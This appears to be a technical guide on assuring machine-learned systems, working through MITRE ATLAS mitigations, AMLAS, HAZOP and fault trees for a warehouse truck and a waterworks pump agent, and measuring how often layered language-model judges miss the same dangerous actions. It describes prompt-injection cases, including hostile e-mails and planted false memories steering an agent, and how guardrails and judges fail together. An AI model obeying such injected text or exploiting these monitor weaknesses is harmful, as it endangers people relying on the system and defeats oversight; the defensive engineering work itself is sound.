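| Pass criterion | Stops at least 0.5 m from a moving dummy in all 50 runs at each load, with the camera fooled and again with the scanner disconnected | No more than 10 misses in 1,000 approaches, using patterns that testers designed against this version | Staff report 9 of 10 patterns that a supervisor has planted |
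| Allocated to | Truck manufacturer | Manufacturer's model team | Warehouse operator |

### Entries that give the truck no requirement

Step 4 rules out much of the catalogue. M0020 to M0022 cover generative models, M0026 to M0033 cover AI agents, and M0034 covers deepfakes. These entries don't apply to the truck, which uses a detector to find people.

An engineer can reject other entries because they would not stop the attacker the manufacturer has assumed. M0002 recommends giving less detail in a model's outputs, M0004 recommends limiting how often users can query the model, and M0012 recommends encrypting it. All three make it harder to study the camera model from outside, but the requirement is already written for an attacker who has a copy. If the manufacturer instead assumed an attacker who had never been able to examine the model, encryption would help justify that assumption and would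 need its own requirement. An engineer who rejects an entry should therefore record the assumption along with the rejection.

M0006 (several models that check one another), M0010 (cleaning up the image) and M0015 (detecting hostile inputs) add no new requirement, because each is a possible way of meeting the limit on missed detections. The model team can choose among them, combine them or use something that ATLAS doesn't list. If the log listed each as a separate requirement, the manufacturer would have to build all three even if one was enough.

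Writing down the path shows that some seemingly irrelevant entries are useful. M0036 recommends limits on the computing resources an AI task can use, and most of its text is about generative services and agents. However, the truck's 0.3-second figure holds only if the camera model finishes on time, and some hostile inputs work by making a model compute for longer. The truck could have a requirement to brake whenever the model fails to return a result within, for example, 0.1 seconds of a frame. Only stopping the overdue task, as one might on a web server, would leave the truck moving without a detector.

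M0014, checking files for tampering, addresses a different cause of the same hazard, in which someone replaces the camera model. The resulting requirement is that the truck shall not move if the model's checksum differs from the released model's.

### How AMLAS gets from the system to the model

The limit of 1 miss in 100 approaches has to be derived, and AMLAS, from the University of York, is one published method for doing so. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, and the first two produce the requirements for the machine-learned model.

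Stage 1 begins with safety requirements for the whole system, which the team must already have from its hazard analysis. These should include a criterion for acceptable risk, based for instance on comparison with an existing system, standards, or the views of experts and users. The team then works out how much of the job the learned component must do. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component has to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The requirement is deliberately worded without machine-learning terms and would suit any technology.

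The allocation depends on what else is in the system. If a part that doesn't use machine learning provides a backup, the learned component may have a less strict requirement. The camera model is allowed 1 miss in 100 approaches because the truck doesn't rely on the camera alone. If it did, the limit would have to be far stricter. A human fallback can also count, but the team has to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

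In Stage 2, the team turns the allocated requirement into quantities that developers can measure on the model's output. One requirement in the example is that the boxes the model draws around pedestrians be no more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A model that never drew a box would satisfy this requirement, so the team also needs others, such as recognising the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing features within 5 pixels of their true position.

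AMLAS always calls for robustness requirements as well as performance requirements. In its examples, the component must work across the expected range of lighting and identify people whatever their pose.

Developers have to use such stand-ins because they can't measure a model's risk directly, but a single score can hide the errors that matter. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70. The team therefore has to validate its requirements through expert review or simulation. In a simulation, the team builds a system that meets the requirements exactly and observes what happens. For the truck, this would mean simulating a camera model that misses 1 approach in 100 and counting the collisions. If there were too many, the requirement would be wrong, even if a real model met it.

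AMLAS admits a security requirement into Stage 2 only if the behaviour it covers affects how safety-critical the model's output is. The limit on missed detections under a printed pattern clearly qualifies, but a requirement to encrypt the model file doesn't. The limit fits best among the robustness requirements. AMLAS illustrates robustness with flooded roads and failing sensors, so a team has to think of the attacker for itself. However, AMLAS also suggests looking at how inputs can vary because of the technology's known failure modes, which helps because weakness to crafted patterns is a well-known failure mode of image models.

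The braking rule from M0009 stays at system level because it involves two sensors and the brakes. The 0.3-second limit also stays at system level. Hawkins and colleagues note that real-time targets depend on the hardware, so a team can't fully specify or test them on the model alone.

AMLAS also requires a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, and the team must report any new failure modes to the people who assess the whole system. For example, testers might find a pattern that makes the model place a person two metres too far away, even though it still detects them. The log would then need a new cause, and the camera model would need a requirement to locate people correctly as well as detect them.

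AMLAS can miss attacks because its argument for the learned component assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. If the hazard analysis never considered printed patterns, a team could follow AMLAS carefully and never test one. AMLAS also focuses mainly on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it suits the truck much better than the waterworks' language-model agent.

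### The hazard study of the TIGARS golf cart

AMLAS therefore depends on a hazard analysis that includes attackers. Bloomfield and colleagues carried one out on the golf cart with the bed problem, a modified Yamaha intended as a taxi on private land. It was the test vehicle of TIGARS, a project by the London consultancy Adelard with City University, two Japanese universities and the Witz Corporation.

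The TIGARS team used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that engineers first developed for chemical plants. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) illustrates the method by combining an item (a valve) with a parameter (flow) and a guideword (too much). A team from several disciplines then assesses the deviation. According to the paper, the method probably does not suit automated vehicles without changes, because the standard has no guidewords for driving tasks. The TIGARS team applied the guidewords to the data passing between components, asking, for example, what would happen if a data flow stopped or a value was wrong.

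The team covered security by adding malicious acts to the possible causes of each deviation. A study of this kind also needs security specialists and safety engineers working together to judge how likely an attack is and what it would lead to. The team assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of the cart, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. They focused on interfaces involving machine-learned components, such as object detection.

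The published extract from the hazard log covers the link from the camera:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guideword | Data flow: no action |
| Deviation | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens |
| Hazard | Spurious safety stopping |
| Mitigations | Cross-check with the laser scanner; checks before each test |
| Recommendations | A diagnostic for failure of the camera feed; a diagnostic check of image quality |

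An accident and an attack share one row here because they have the same effect on the cart. The cart makes an emergency stop when its cruise control fails, and the team considered frequent emergency stops a hazard in themselves. An attacker might also choose when the cart stops, for instance in the middle of a junction.

The two checks recommended for the golf cart are much more specific than a catalogue line. MITRE's entire note linking M0003 to model evasion is "Hardened models are more difficult to evade," which includes nothing a tester could carry out. For the golf cart, a tester can unplug the camera or smear grease on the lens and see whether the cart raises an alarm.

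The checks are not yet complete requirements because they lack limits on how long the feed may go without an image and how poor an image may get. The truck's manufacturer would have to add both. The time limit would depend on the stopping distance, since the truck travels another 0.2 m for every tenth of a second it waits for a missing image. Neither check would catch a printed pattern that keeps the model from detecting a person, because the camera would still be working and the image would be sharp. Covering that case requires another row for the model's output, with "person reported as absent" as the deviation.

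The cart was a research vehicle not developed to any automotive standard, and the team applied only one step of a seven-step process, the preliminary risk analysis. The later steps narrow the results to specific attack scenarios and rank them by required skill and potential harm. The study is therefore good evidence that safety engineers can cover attacks and faults in a single analysis, but weaker evidence about which attacks on a finished vehicle matter most.

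### The case for starting from the catalogue

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues that developers of products with machine-learned components rarely use traditional hazard analysis because it relies on experts and takes a lot of labour. It proposes that language models do part of the analysis while people oversee the critical steps. It is a position paper with a worked example, so the labour saving is expected but not yet shown. Meanwhile, a small firm without a safety engineer can read through 37 mitigation entries in a day, which is better than doing no analysis.

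The stronger argument for the catalogue is that it covers attacks an analyst might not know about. Cunningham and Dotter explain that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional cybersecurity models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI creates. A HAZOP doesn't fill that gap by itself, because guidewords such as "no action" and "value incorrect" are general prompts. An analyst who has never heard of a printed pattern that hides people won't think of one after reading "value incorrect".

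A catalogue also provides shared names. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK, which many ATLAS techniques refer to, a "common language" for defenders. If the truck's manufacturer, the warehouse operator and a test laboratory all use the identifier AML.T0015 for evading an AI model, they can compare records without first agreeing on terms.

These are good reasons to use the catalogue to find causes, but not to let it set the requirements. Someone who works through the entries will consider printed patterns but not dim light, and will have no prompt to calculate a stopping distance. They may also focus too narrowly on the model. On the golf cart, the TIGARS team found that an attacker could falsify the data sent to the speed planner, an ordinary component, and so drive the cart into obstacles that the laser scanner had correctly detected.

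The catalogue is most useful at steps 2 and 4. At step 2, an engineer can go along the path and ask which techniques could enter at each point. *Impact of security on safety* (Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher) recommends reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, and also whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats arrives. A new release of ATLAS is new threat information, so it is a reason to return to the catalogue and review the analysis.

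At the waterworks, such a review might turn up a case study in which researchers sent hostile text to ChatGPT through an e-mail or a document. According to MITRE, the text made ChatGPT store false memories directing it to carry out the attacker's instructions in later conversations. If the pump agent has a memory, this is a new cause for the hazard log. The fixed limit in the pump controller needs no change, but engineers would need to rewrite a requirement they had based on M0030, which restricts an agent's tools while untrusted text is in the model's context. The e-mail may no longer be in the context when the agent acts on the planted memory, so the requirement must also treat the agent's memory as untrusted text.

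## Where should a control go, and can it create a hazard?

Suppose the waterworks decides to reject any pump set point outside 3 to 6 bar. A check in the pump controller catches out-of-range values from both the agent and an operator typing at the console. The operator's values would bypass a check in the software tool that passes on the agent's commands. Either position satisfies M0033, because MITRE recommends only that validation take place outside the agent. A hazard log that cites M0033 would therefore not show which position was chosen.

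### Counting what has to go wrong

Engineers can use a fault tree to compare positions for a control. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and traces it down through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that could cause it. According to *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024), the method dates from the early 1960s, and American aviation and nuclear regulators require it.

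A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the event at the top of a fault tree. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) gives a small tree with the cut sets {A, D}, {B, C}, {A} and {E, F}. Since A alone causes the event, {A, D} is not minimal. The paper suggests that security testers use such results to choose targets, for example by checking how easily an attacker could trigger A.

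An attack can appear in the tree beside ordinary failures. For the waterworks, with the three causes from the bow-tie, the minimal cut sets would be:

| Control | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| None | {hostile e-mail}, {agent's unit error}, {operator's typing error} |
| Mail filter | {hostile e-mail, filter misses it}, {agent's unit error}, {operator's typing error} |
| Limit in the agent's tool | {hostile e-mail, limit fails}, {agent's unit error, limit fails}, {operator's typing error} |
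| Limit in the pump controller | {hostile e-mail, limit fails}, {agent's unit error, limit fails}, {operator's typing error, limit fails} |

Only the limit in the controller leaves no single event that can cause the hazard.

### Choosing a control and its position together

Trentinaglia, Koch and Bodden (2026), in *Using Attack and Failure Propagation Analysis for Context-Aware Security Control Suggestions*, describe a partly automated method for this. An engineer starts by filling a catalogue of threat types. Each has one or more kinds of failure that it can cause in the messages between components:

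- **Omission:** a message does not arrive.
- **Commission:** a component sends a message that it shouldn't.
- **Value:** a message has the wrong content.

The catalogue links threat types to control types. Each link records which failures the control can counter and where it has to go: at the sender, at the receiver, on the connection between them, or at the trust boundary around the sender or receiver. A trust boundary separates a group of trusted components from everything else.

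The failure kind and the control's position belong to the link because one control can do different jobs in different places. In the sample catalogue, a message filter at the boundary around a receiver counters false messages from an attacker who impersonates another component. At the boundary around a component under attack, it can block a flood of messages so that the component continues to send its own. But the filter can't detect that a genuine message never arrived. The "mitigates" links in ATLAS include neither the failure kind nor the position, so a team would have to add both.

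The software then calculates the minimal cut sets from a fault tree that includes attacks. The engineer ranks the threats, perhaps starting with those that appear in the most cut sets. For the top-ranked threat, the software lists suitable controls, starting with those that would also counter other threats. The engineer chooses and places controls, the software recalculates the cut sets, and the process repeats until the smallest set contains as many events as the engineer considers enough.

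### The headlamps and the cruise control

In Trentinaglia and colleagues' example, two functions use a car's camera. Adaptive cruise control compares camera and radar data to keep its distance and brake. The headlamp system uses the camera to dim the lights for oncoming traffic and also responds to a dashboard button, whose signal passes through a computer called the body control module.

There are two threats. A fake camera could send manipulated images (T1), or a flood of messages could make the body control module unresponsive (T2). The minimal cut sets are:

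- Phantom braking, when the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there: {T1, wrong radar value}
- Unexpected loss of headlight: {T1}, {T2}

Phantom braking needs two events because the cruise control checks the camera against the radar. The headlamp system has no second source to check against, so a false report of an oncoming car is enough to leave the driver without the light. The flood is also enough by itself, because it keeps the driver's request from reaching the headlamps.

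The radar protects against phantom braking, but the example doesn't include the opposite hazard, failing to brake for a real obstacle. If the cruise control brakes only when both sensors agree, either one could cause that hazard by missing the obstacle. The warehouse truck brakes when either sensor reports something, so one false reading stops it. A team therefore has to calculate cut sets for each hazard separately.

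T1 appears in two of the three sets, so the engineer deals with it first. The finished design has a message filter at the trust boundary, a signature check in the headlamp system to authenticate messages, and a watchdog that restarts the body control module if it stops responding. If the failure of each control counts as one more event, the paper's diagram implies these new sets:

- Phantom braking: {T1, filter fails, wrong radar value}
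- Loss of headlight: {T1, filter fails, signature check fails}, {T2, filter fails, watchdog fails}

The smallest set has grown from one event to three. However, the filter appears in every set, so an attacker who disables it removes a layer from all of them at once. Whether layers count as barriers depends partly on whether they can fail together.

The number of events also doesn't show how likely they are. An attacker might wait until the radar is faulty. Nigam and colleagues say that safety calculations based on the probability of random faults don't make sense once attacks are included, and that engineers lack a technique to replace them.

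### How much the evaluation shows

Trentinaglia and colleagues tested the method on one case, the example headlamp system from ISO 21434, a car cybersecurity standard. They filled the catalogue with selected MITRE controls and found that their notation could represent both the system and the catalogue. They also checked the suggested controls and positions by hand, and judged that they were reasonable and covered every threat.

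The researchers acknowledge that one case can't establish that the method works for every system, and that the person who developed it also designed and ran the study. They discussed the work with outside experts to reduce this bias. But nobody tested attacks on the headlamp system with and without the controls, so the study doesn't measure how many fake images the filter or signature check would stop. It also didn't compare engineers who used the tool with engineers who worked without it. The study is evidence that the method can be applied to a realistic design, but it doesn't show that applying the method makes the design safer.

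Like the golf cart's camera checks, the sample catalogue would miss the truck's printed pattern, because the image is genuine and the failure happens in the model. The manufacturer could add the pattern as a threat type that causes an omission in the model's output. It would then look for controls that don't depend on that output, such as the laser scanner.

### How a control can add a cause

Trentinaglia and colleagues warn about two of the controls in their example. A misconfigured message filter may block safety-critical messages, and an attacker may exploit a watchdog, which restarts unresponsive devices, to put a device out of action. If a restart takes two seconds and the attacker makes the body control module hang every five seconds, the module would be unavailable at least 40 per cent of the time, even with the watchdog working as designed.

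Their catalogue records the failures that a threat causes and those that a control counters, but it has no field for failures that a control causes. Recalculating the cut sets can therefore make the design look better with every added control, unless the engineer also models each control as a component that can fail.

The dashboard button for the headlamps is outside the trust boundary, so its signal may have to pass through the filter. If so, {filter blocks the button's signal} is a new minimal cut set for loss of headlight. One wrong setting could then leave the driver without light, even without an attacker. The manufacturer could give the button a separate wire to the headlamps, but would then have to consider who could tamper with that wire.

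Safety controls can give an attacker a new target. Nigam and colleagues use the example of an airbag that inflates only if a voter, a component that compares signals, finds that a crash sensor and a gyroscope agree. The voter protects against a single faulty sensor, but an attacker who tampers with the voter may be able to set off the airbag.

### Conflicts in four ATLAS entries

Several ATLAS mitigations could create hazards in the truck or the waterworks. Unless noted otherwise, the examples below are inferences from what ATLAS recommends, not warnings from MITRE.

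**Serving the model from the cloud (M0017)** makes the model harder to steal, but it adds delay. If sending an image and receiving the answer takes 0.15 seconds, the truck travels another 0.3 m and a person walking towards it covers about 0.2 m, so the detection point moves from 4.1 m to about 4.6 m. If the connection fails for a full second and the truck keeps acting on the last answer, the gap between them shrinks by 3.5 m. The truck could brake whenever it loses the connection, but then anyone with a radio jammer could stop every truck in the warehouse. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design and argument patterns, mentions work in which similar attacks, such as resource exhaustion, forced a system into its safe state.

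**Hiding confidence scores (M0002)** makes it harder for an attacker to refine a hostile pattern. But the truck might have a monitor that slows it down when the camera model's confidence is low. If the manufacturer removes the scores from the model's output, the monitor loses its input and the truck doesn't slow down in dim light. MITRE recommends limiting outputs to those the application requires, so the manufacturer can still send the scores to the monitor over an internal connection and leave them out of anything an outsider can query.

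**Resource limits (M0036)** can stop a task halfway. Suppose the agent must shift load from one pump to another. It lowers the first pump from 5 bar to 3, then reaches its limit on tool calls before raising the second from 3 bar to 5. Both set points are within the permitted range, so the controller's fixed limit isn't triggered, but the district may not get enough water pressure. MITRE recommends "safe termination conditions", though the stated purpose is to stop one task from exhausting shared resources. At the waterworks, safe termination would mean completing both changes or undoing the first.

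**Human approval (M0029)** takes time and attention. If a main bursts and the agent proposes starting the standby pump, the pressure keeps falling while the request waits for an operator who is dealing with the burst. Frequent requests also make careful reading less likely, because an operator who has approved 59 harmless changes during a shift has little reason to study the next one. MITRE acknowledges that approvals add overhead and advises matching oversight to a task's consequences. A team that does this should also consider the consequences of waiting. The waterworks could let the standby pump start automatically and require approval to stop it.

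### Cases from hospitals and industrial plants

Ordinary antivirus software has already caused this kind of problem. The HIPAA Journal's *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure* describes a 2016 case at a US hospital in which a computer lost contact with the monitor showing a heart patient's physiological data, and the screen went black. Staff needed about five minutes to restart the application while the patient lay sedated.

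Techdirt's *Heart Surgery Stalled For Five Minutes Thanks To Errant Anti-Virus Scan* gives the manufacturer Merge's explanation to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The hospital's antivirus software ran a scan every hour, and one that began during the procedure froze access to the data. Merge said that the hospital had ignored its instructions to exclude certain folders from scanning. This account blames the customer, so it isn't neutral, but it identifies a setting that an analysis of the scanner could have caught.

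FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017) warns that, in another Merge product, an antivirus scan may mistake a newly captured eye image for an unwanted file and permanently delete it. Both cases are omissions in the terms of the headlamp example, because the data doesn't reach the person who needs it.

Changing the settings doesn't always remove the conflict. SecurityWeek reports that, according to a Siemens advisory about its process control systems, which run industrial plants, Microsoft's Defender Antivirus had no alert-only setting. If a plant set Defender to ignore a threat, operators received no warning of malware. With other settings, Defender might delete or quarantine a file the plant needed, even after a false alarm. Siemens recommends grouping devices and choosing different settings for each group.

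These cases don't show how often defences for AI models cause harm. But a guardrail that wrongly blocks a pump command would have much the same effect as a scanner that wrongly removes a file.

### Resolving a conflict

Some catalogue entries include advice on side effects. MITRE's *Antivirus/Antimalware* (2019), an entry for industrial control systems in the ATT&CK catalogue, recommends limiting antivirus software to equipment that isn't involved in critical or real-time operations, and testing the software in a representative environment before installing it. An engineer could apply the same advice to a guardrail by keeping it out of the emergency stop's path and replaying normal commands through it before use.

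Analysts have less help with conflicts that no catalogue mentions. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) distinguishes four relationships between safety and security measures: one may depend on the other, or they may reinforce each other, conflict, or have no effect on each other. Its example of a conflict is a locked door, which keeps intruders out but traps people in a fire. The survey found that none of the modelling methods it reviewed had introduced new ways to represent these relationships or measure dependencies between them. A combined fault and attack tree can include a conflict only if someone has already recognised it.

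Once the conflict is known, developers can either find another mechanism or give one aim priority, according to Nigam and colleagues. They recommend doing this early, because fewer solutions remain late in development. The comparison can also show that some controls are unnecessary. For instance, a code that authenticates messages also detects accidental corruption, so a separate corruption check may be redundant.

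Always giving safety priority can hide part of the problem. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) warns that the usual precedence of safety leads to oversimplified security assurance, and notes that safety and security specialists often work in separate places. If the car manufacturer removed the message filter because it might block the headlamp button, the manufacturer would reduce one cause of an accident but leave another, the fake camera.

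Every new control should therefore go back through hazard analysis as a change to the system. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher's advice to review the analysis when a safety-related component changes supports this rule. The team should ask what happens if the control acts when it shouldn't, fails to act, acts too late, or acts because an attacker wants it to. Even the fixed limit in the pump controller raises new questions:

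| Deviation | Possible effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a value that operators need | Firefighters need 6.5 bar, but the pump stays at 6 | A supervised override that expires |
| Rejects a value without reporting it | The agent reports a pressure increase that never happened | The controller reports the rejection and the actual set point |
| Checks a value too late | The pump briefly follows a dangerous command | The controller checks before it applies the value |
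| Receives a stream of invalid values from an attacker | Rejection alarms hide a more urgent alarm | The console groups repeated alarms |

The responses are new controls too, so the team has to analyse them. If the override were a software setting, the agent might be able to change it, and a hostile e-mail could again cause the pump to exceed 6 bar. A key switch on the controller's cabinet would keep the override out of the agent's reach, provided nobody leaves the key in it.

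## When does a mitigation count as a barrier?

A key switch keeps the override for the waterworks' pressure limit out of the agent's reach, but the limit has to meet other conditions before it counts as a barrier. Chemical engineers have worked these conditions out in detail because they put barriers into a calculation called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply by the chance that each protection fails when called upon:

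*f* = *f*₀ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ …

Here *f*₀ is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, each *p* is one layer's probability of failure on demand, and *f* is the yearly frequency of harm. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report written after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, also includes factors for circumstances, such as the chance that spilled fuel ignites. Engineers then add up the results for all initiating events and compare the total with a target. In the simplest version, they round each factor to an order of magnitude.

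One wrongly credited layer can therefore make a plant look ten times safer than it is. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its consequence, unaffected by the initiating event or by any other layer. The entry lists seven core attributes. For the pressure limit, they lead to questions like these:

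| Attribute | Question for the pressure limit |
|---|---|
| Independence | Does the limit still work after a hostile e-mail has fooled the agent and the other layers have failed? |
| Functionality | Does it reject the value before the pump responds, in every operating mode? |
| Integrity | Do its design and upkeep justify the claimed probability of failure? |
| Reliability | Will it keep working to its specification until the next test? |
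| Auditability | Can an inspector read the stored values and try commands outside them? |
| Access security | Who can change the limit, at the cabinet or over the network? |
| Management of change | Does someone review each controller update before installing it? |

*Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a guide from the consultancy Primatech, sets three minimum tests: a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. Primatech adds that a safeguard can pass for one scenario and fail for another. For example, if an operator's error starts the scenario, a safeguard that relies on the same operator earns no credit. At the waterworks, an operator's approval might count as a barrier to a hostile e-mail, but not to that operator's own typing error.

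According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, teams usually settle effectiveness and independence during the analysis but often ignore the third test, auditability, until someone has to do an audit.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, also limits how much risk reduction can be claimed for a plant's ordinary control system. Kenexis, another consultancy, says in a podcast that the limit for such a layer is a factor of 10, and that one scenario can include no more than two items from the control system. Slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) give the figure as less than 10, and define the control system as everything needed for basic process control, including operators' actions.

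The cap affects the waterworks because the limit is in the ordinary pump controller. The waterworks shouldn't claim that the limit fails less than once in ten demands, however simple its code is. An agent that changes set points is arguably part of the control system too. If the agent's bad command is one of the two permitted items and the limit is the other, the operator's approval gets no credit as a barrier. A mechanical relief valve doesn't count toward the two.

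### Detection needs a response in time

AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines an interlock system as one that detects an abnormal condition and then either halts the action or starts to correct it. A log or an alarm can be part of a barrier only if it belongs to a chain like this that detects a problem, decides how to respond and acts before anyone gets hurt.

Suppose a main bursts 180 seconds after the pump goes to 9 bar. The log updates every 30 seconds, and software takes 10 seconds to detect the bad command. An operator takes 60 seconds to notice the alarm and another 60 to decide, and the pump takes 40 seconds to slow down. The full response takes 200 seconds, so the main bursts even though every part worked as designed. If the software stops the pump without waiting for the operator, the response takes 80 seconds.

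The chain is also less reliable than its best part. If the software detects 95 per cent of bad commands, the operator responds in time to 90 per cent of alarms and the pump stops in response to 99 per cent of stop commands, the chain works 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 85 per cent of the time. It fails about once in seven, so quoting the detector's miss rate of one in twenty would overstate the protection. *Rules for Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a summary by the training firm Petro Solutions, accordingly calls for functional tests of every component, from the sensor through the logic to the part that acts.

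### The catalogue entries against the conditions

The verdicts below apply to one scenario, in which a hostile e-mail leads the agent to order a pressure outside 3 to 6 bar.

| Measure | Can it stop the command in time? | Does it work once the e-mail has fooled the agent? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0021 Guidelines | Only if the model follows them | No | None as a layer |
| M0022 Model alignment | Only if training holds | No | None as a layer |
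| M0020 Guardrail, language-model judge | Yes, if the command waits for the verdict | Partly | Disputed |
| M0020 Guardrail, fixed rule outside the agent | Yes | Yes | Candidate |
| M0026 to M0028 Tool permissions | Not while the agent keeps its set-point tool | Yes, if another system enforces them | None here |
| M0029 Human approval | Yes, if the command waits | Only if the operator sees the real command | Small, with evidence |
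| M0030 Restricting tools on untrusted data | Yes | Yes, if separate software tracks the e-mail | Candidate, for this cause only |
| M0024 Logging | No | Yes | None alone |
| Pressure limit in the controller | Yes | Yes | Barrier, up to a factor of 10 |

Guidelines and alignment can still be useful, because an agent that ignores 90% of hostile e-mails issues fewer dangerous commands. This benefit lowers *f*₀, the frequency of the initiating event, so also crediting it as a protection layer would count the same refusals twice.

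How well tool permissions protect depends heavily on whose permissions they copy. In M0027, MITRE advises that an agent acting for a user should have no permission that the user lacks. If operators are allowed to set 8 bar in an emergency, an agent can follow this advice and still be allowed to set 8 bar. A permission limited to 3–6 bar would prevent this, but it would be the same control as the fixed rule.

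M0030 has a similar problem. The waterworks agent reads suppliers' e-mails as part of its job, so a strict block on tools after every e-mail would leave it unable to do much. If the waterworks relaxes the block to "ask an operator first", which MITRE also suggests, the mitigation becomes human approval again, and the waterworks must not count the same operator as two barriers.

A language-model judge is a separate model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. It can fail on management of change even if nobody at the waterworks changes anything. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that a provider had served an unrequested model version in 50 of 112 batches of calls to one judge. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only trace was a field recording which model had answered. An owner who didn't store that field would have been auditing a different version of the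 judge from the one in use.

The pressure limit does best, but it can't be credited against a fault in the controller itself, since the same fault may disable the limit. It also lets through any harmful command between 3 and 6 bar.

### What independence is worth

Suppose the waterworks receives 50 hostile inputs a year and the agent obeys every one that reaches it and survives checking. Three language models stand in the way: one filters the mail, one reviews the agent's plan and one judges the final command. Each fails once in ten. If they fail independently, the yearly number of dangerous commands is

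50 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 50 × 0.001 = 0.05

or one in 20 years. But suppose an e-mail that fools the first model is harder than average, so that the second and third each fail half the time once the earlier ones have failed. Then the figure is

50 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

which is 25 times higher. At the extreme, where an e-mail that fools one model always fools the others, the figure is 5 a year and the second and third models add nothing.

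*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Software doesn't help much with this. According to GE Vernova's manual *Safeguards and IPLs*, its LOPA program multiplies the failure probabilities of all the safeguards that users have qualified as independent by answering a checklist.

For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact correction. If the layers fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their failures have correlation *ρ*, both fail with probability

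*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When each layer has a failure probability of 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If the second layer fails half the time after the first has failed, the joint probability is 0.05 and the correlation is about 0.44.

Measured correlations between language-model judges are close to that. Yang collected verdicts from four language-model judges and a layer of 174 fixed text patterns on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The median correlation between misses across the six pairs of judges was 0.43, if sending an action to a human counts as a miss.

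Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both judges. In fact 5.2 per cent did, so when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. A third Claude judge caught only 3 of the 29 actions that both had missed. If the waterworks' three models behaved like these, 50 hostile inputs would produce about 2.3 dangerous commands a year, which is again about 25 times the figure of 0.09 obtained by multiplying the separate miss rates.

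Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric-mean miss rate. The three Claude judges together were equivalent to about 1.5 layers and missed 26 of the 560 actions. Any one judge combined with the fixed patterns was equivalent to about 2 layers, and each of these pairs missed only 7 to 10 actions.

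Two unlike layers did better than three similar ones, but a layer can fail independently of the others and still perform poorly. In one collection of cases, mostly about cloud computing and databases, the patterns missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions because nobody had written them for that field. Yang also says that the tests found no coupling between patterns and judges, which is weaker than establishing independence, and no attacker adapted to the checks.

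### Where common causes come from

A common cause is a single condition that makes several layers fail. Primatech's rule is to credit only one of those layers. For AI safeguards, the most obvious common cause is a shared base model. If the waterworks builds its mail filter, agent and command judge on one model, wording that misleads the filter has a good chance of misleading the agent and the judge too, even if each has different instructions.

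Different models can share training data and the mistakes that come with it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's test of programs that people had written independently for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, since people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. The paper also cites a study of code written by twelve language models for 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain expected from independent failures.

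Using a second judge from another company may therefore help less than expected. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the four others gave 1.26 to 1.43 layers, about the same as two judges from one vendor.

Layers can also share context. If a command judge reads the agent's own explanation ("the supplier has raised the pump's rated pressure"), the attacker's false claim can reach the judge through it. Giving the judge only the pump number, the current pressure and the proposed pressure prevents this, but it also removes information that could expose the attack.

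Some overlap comes from the difficulty of the input rather than from how the layers are built. An e-mail that perfectly imitates a supplier's notice is hard for every model and for an experienced operator. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an open language model and found that the difficulty of the harmful request explained 71 per cent of the association among safeguards other than the strongest one. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges range from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method. The cause of the overlap doesn't change the yearly count of dangerous commands, but it does change the remedy. Against a perfect imitation, checking the pipe's pressure rating would help the waterworks more than having another model or person read the e-mail.

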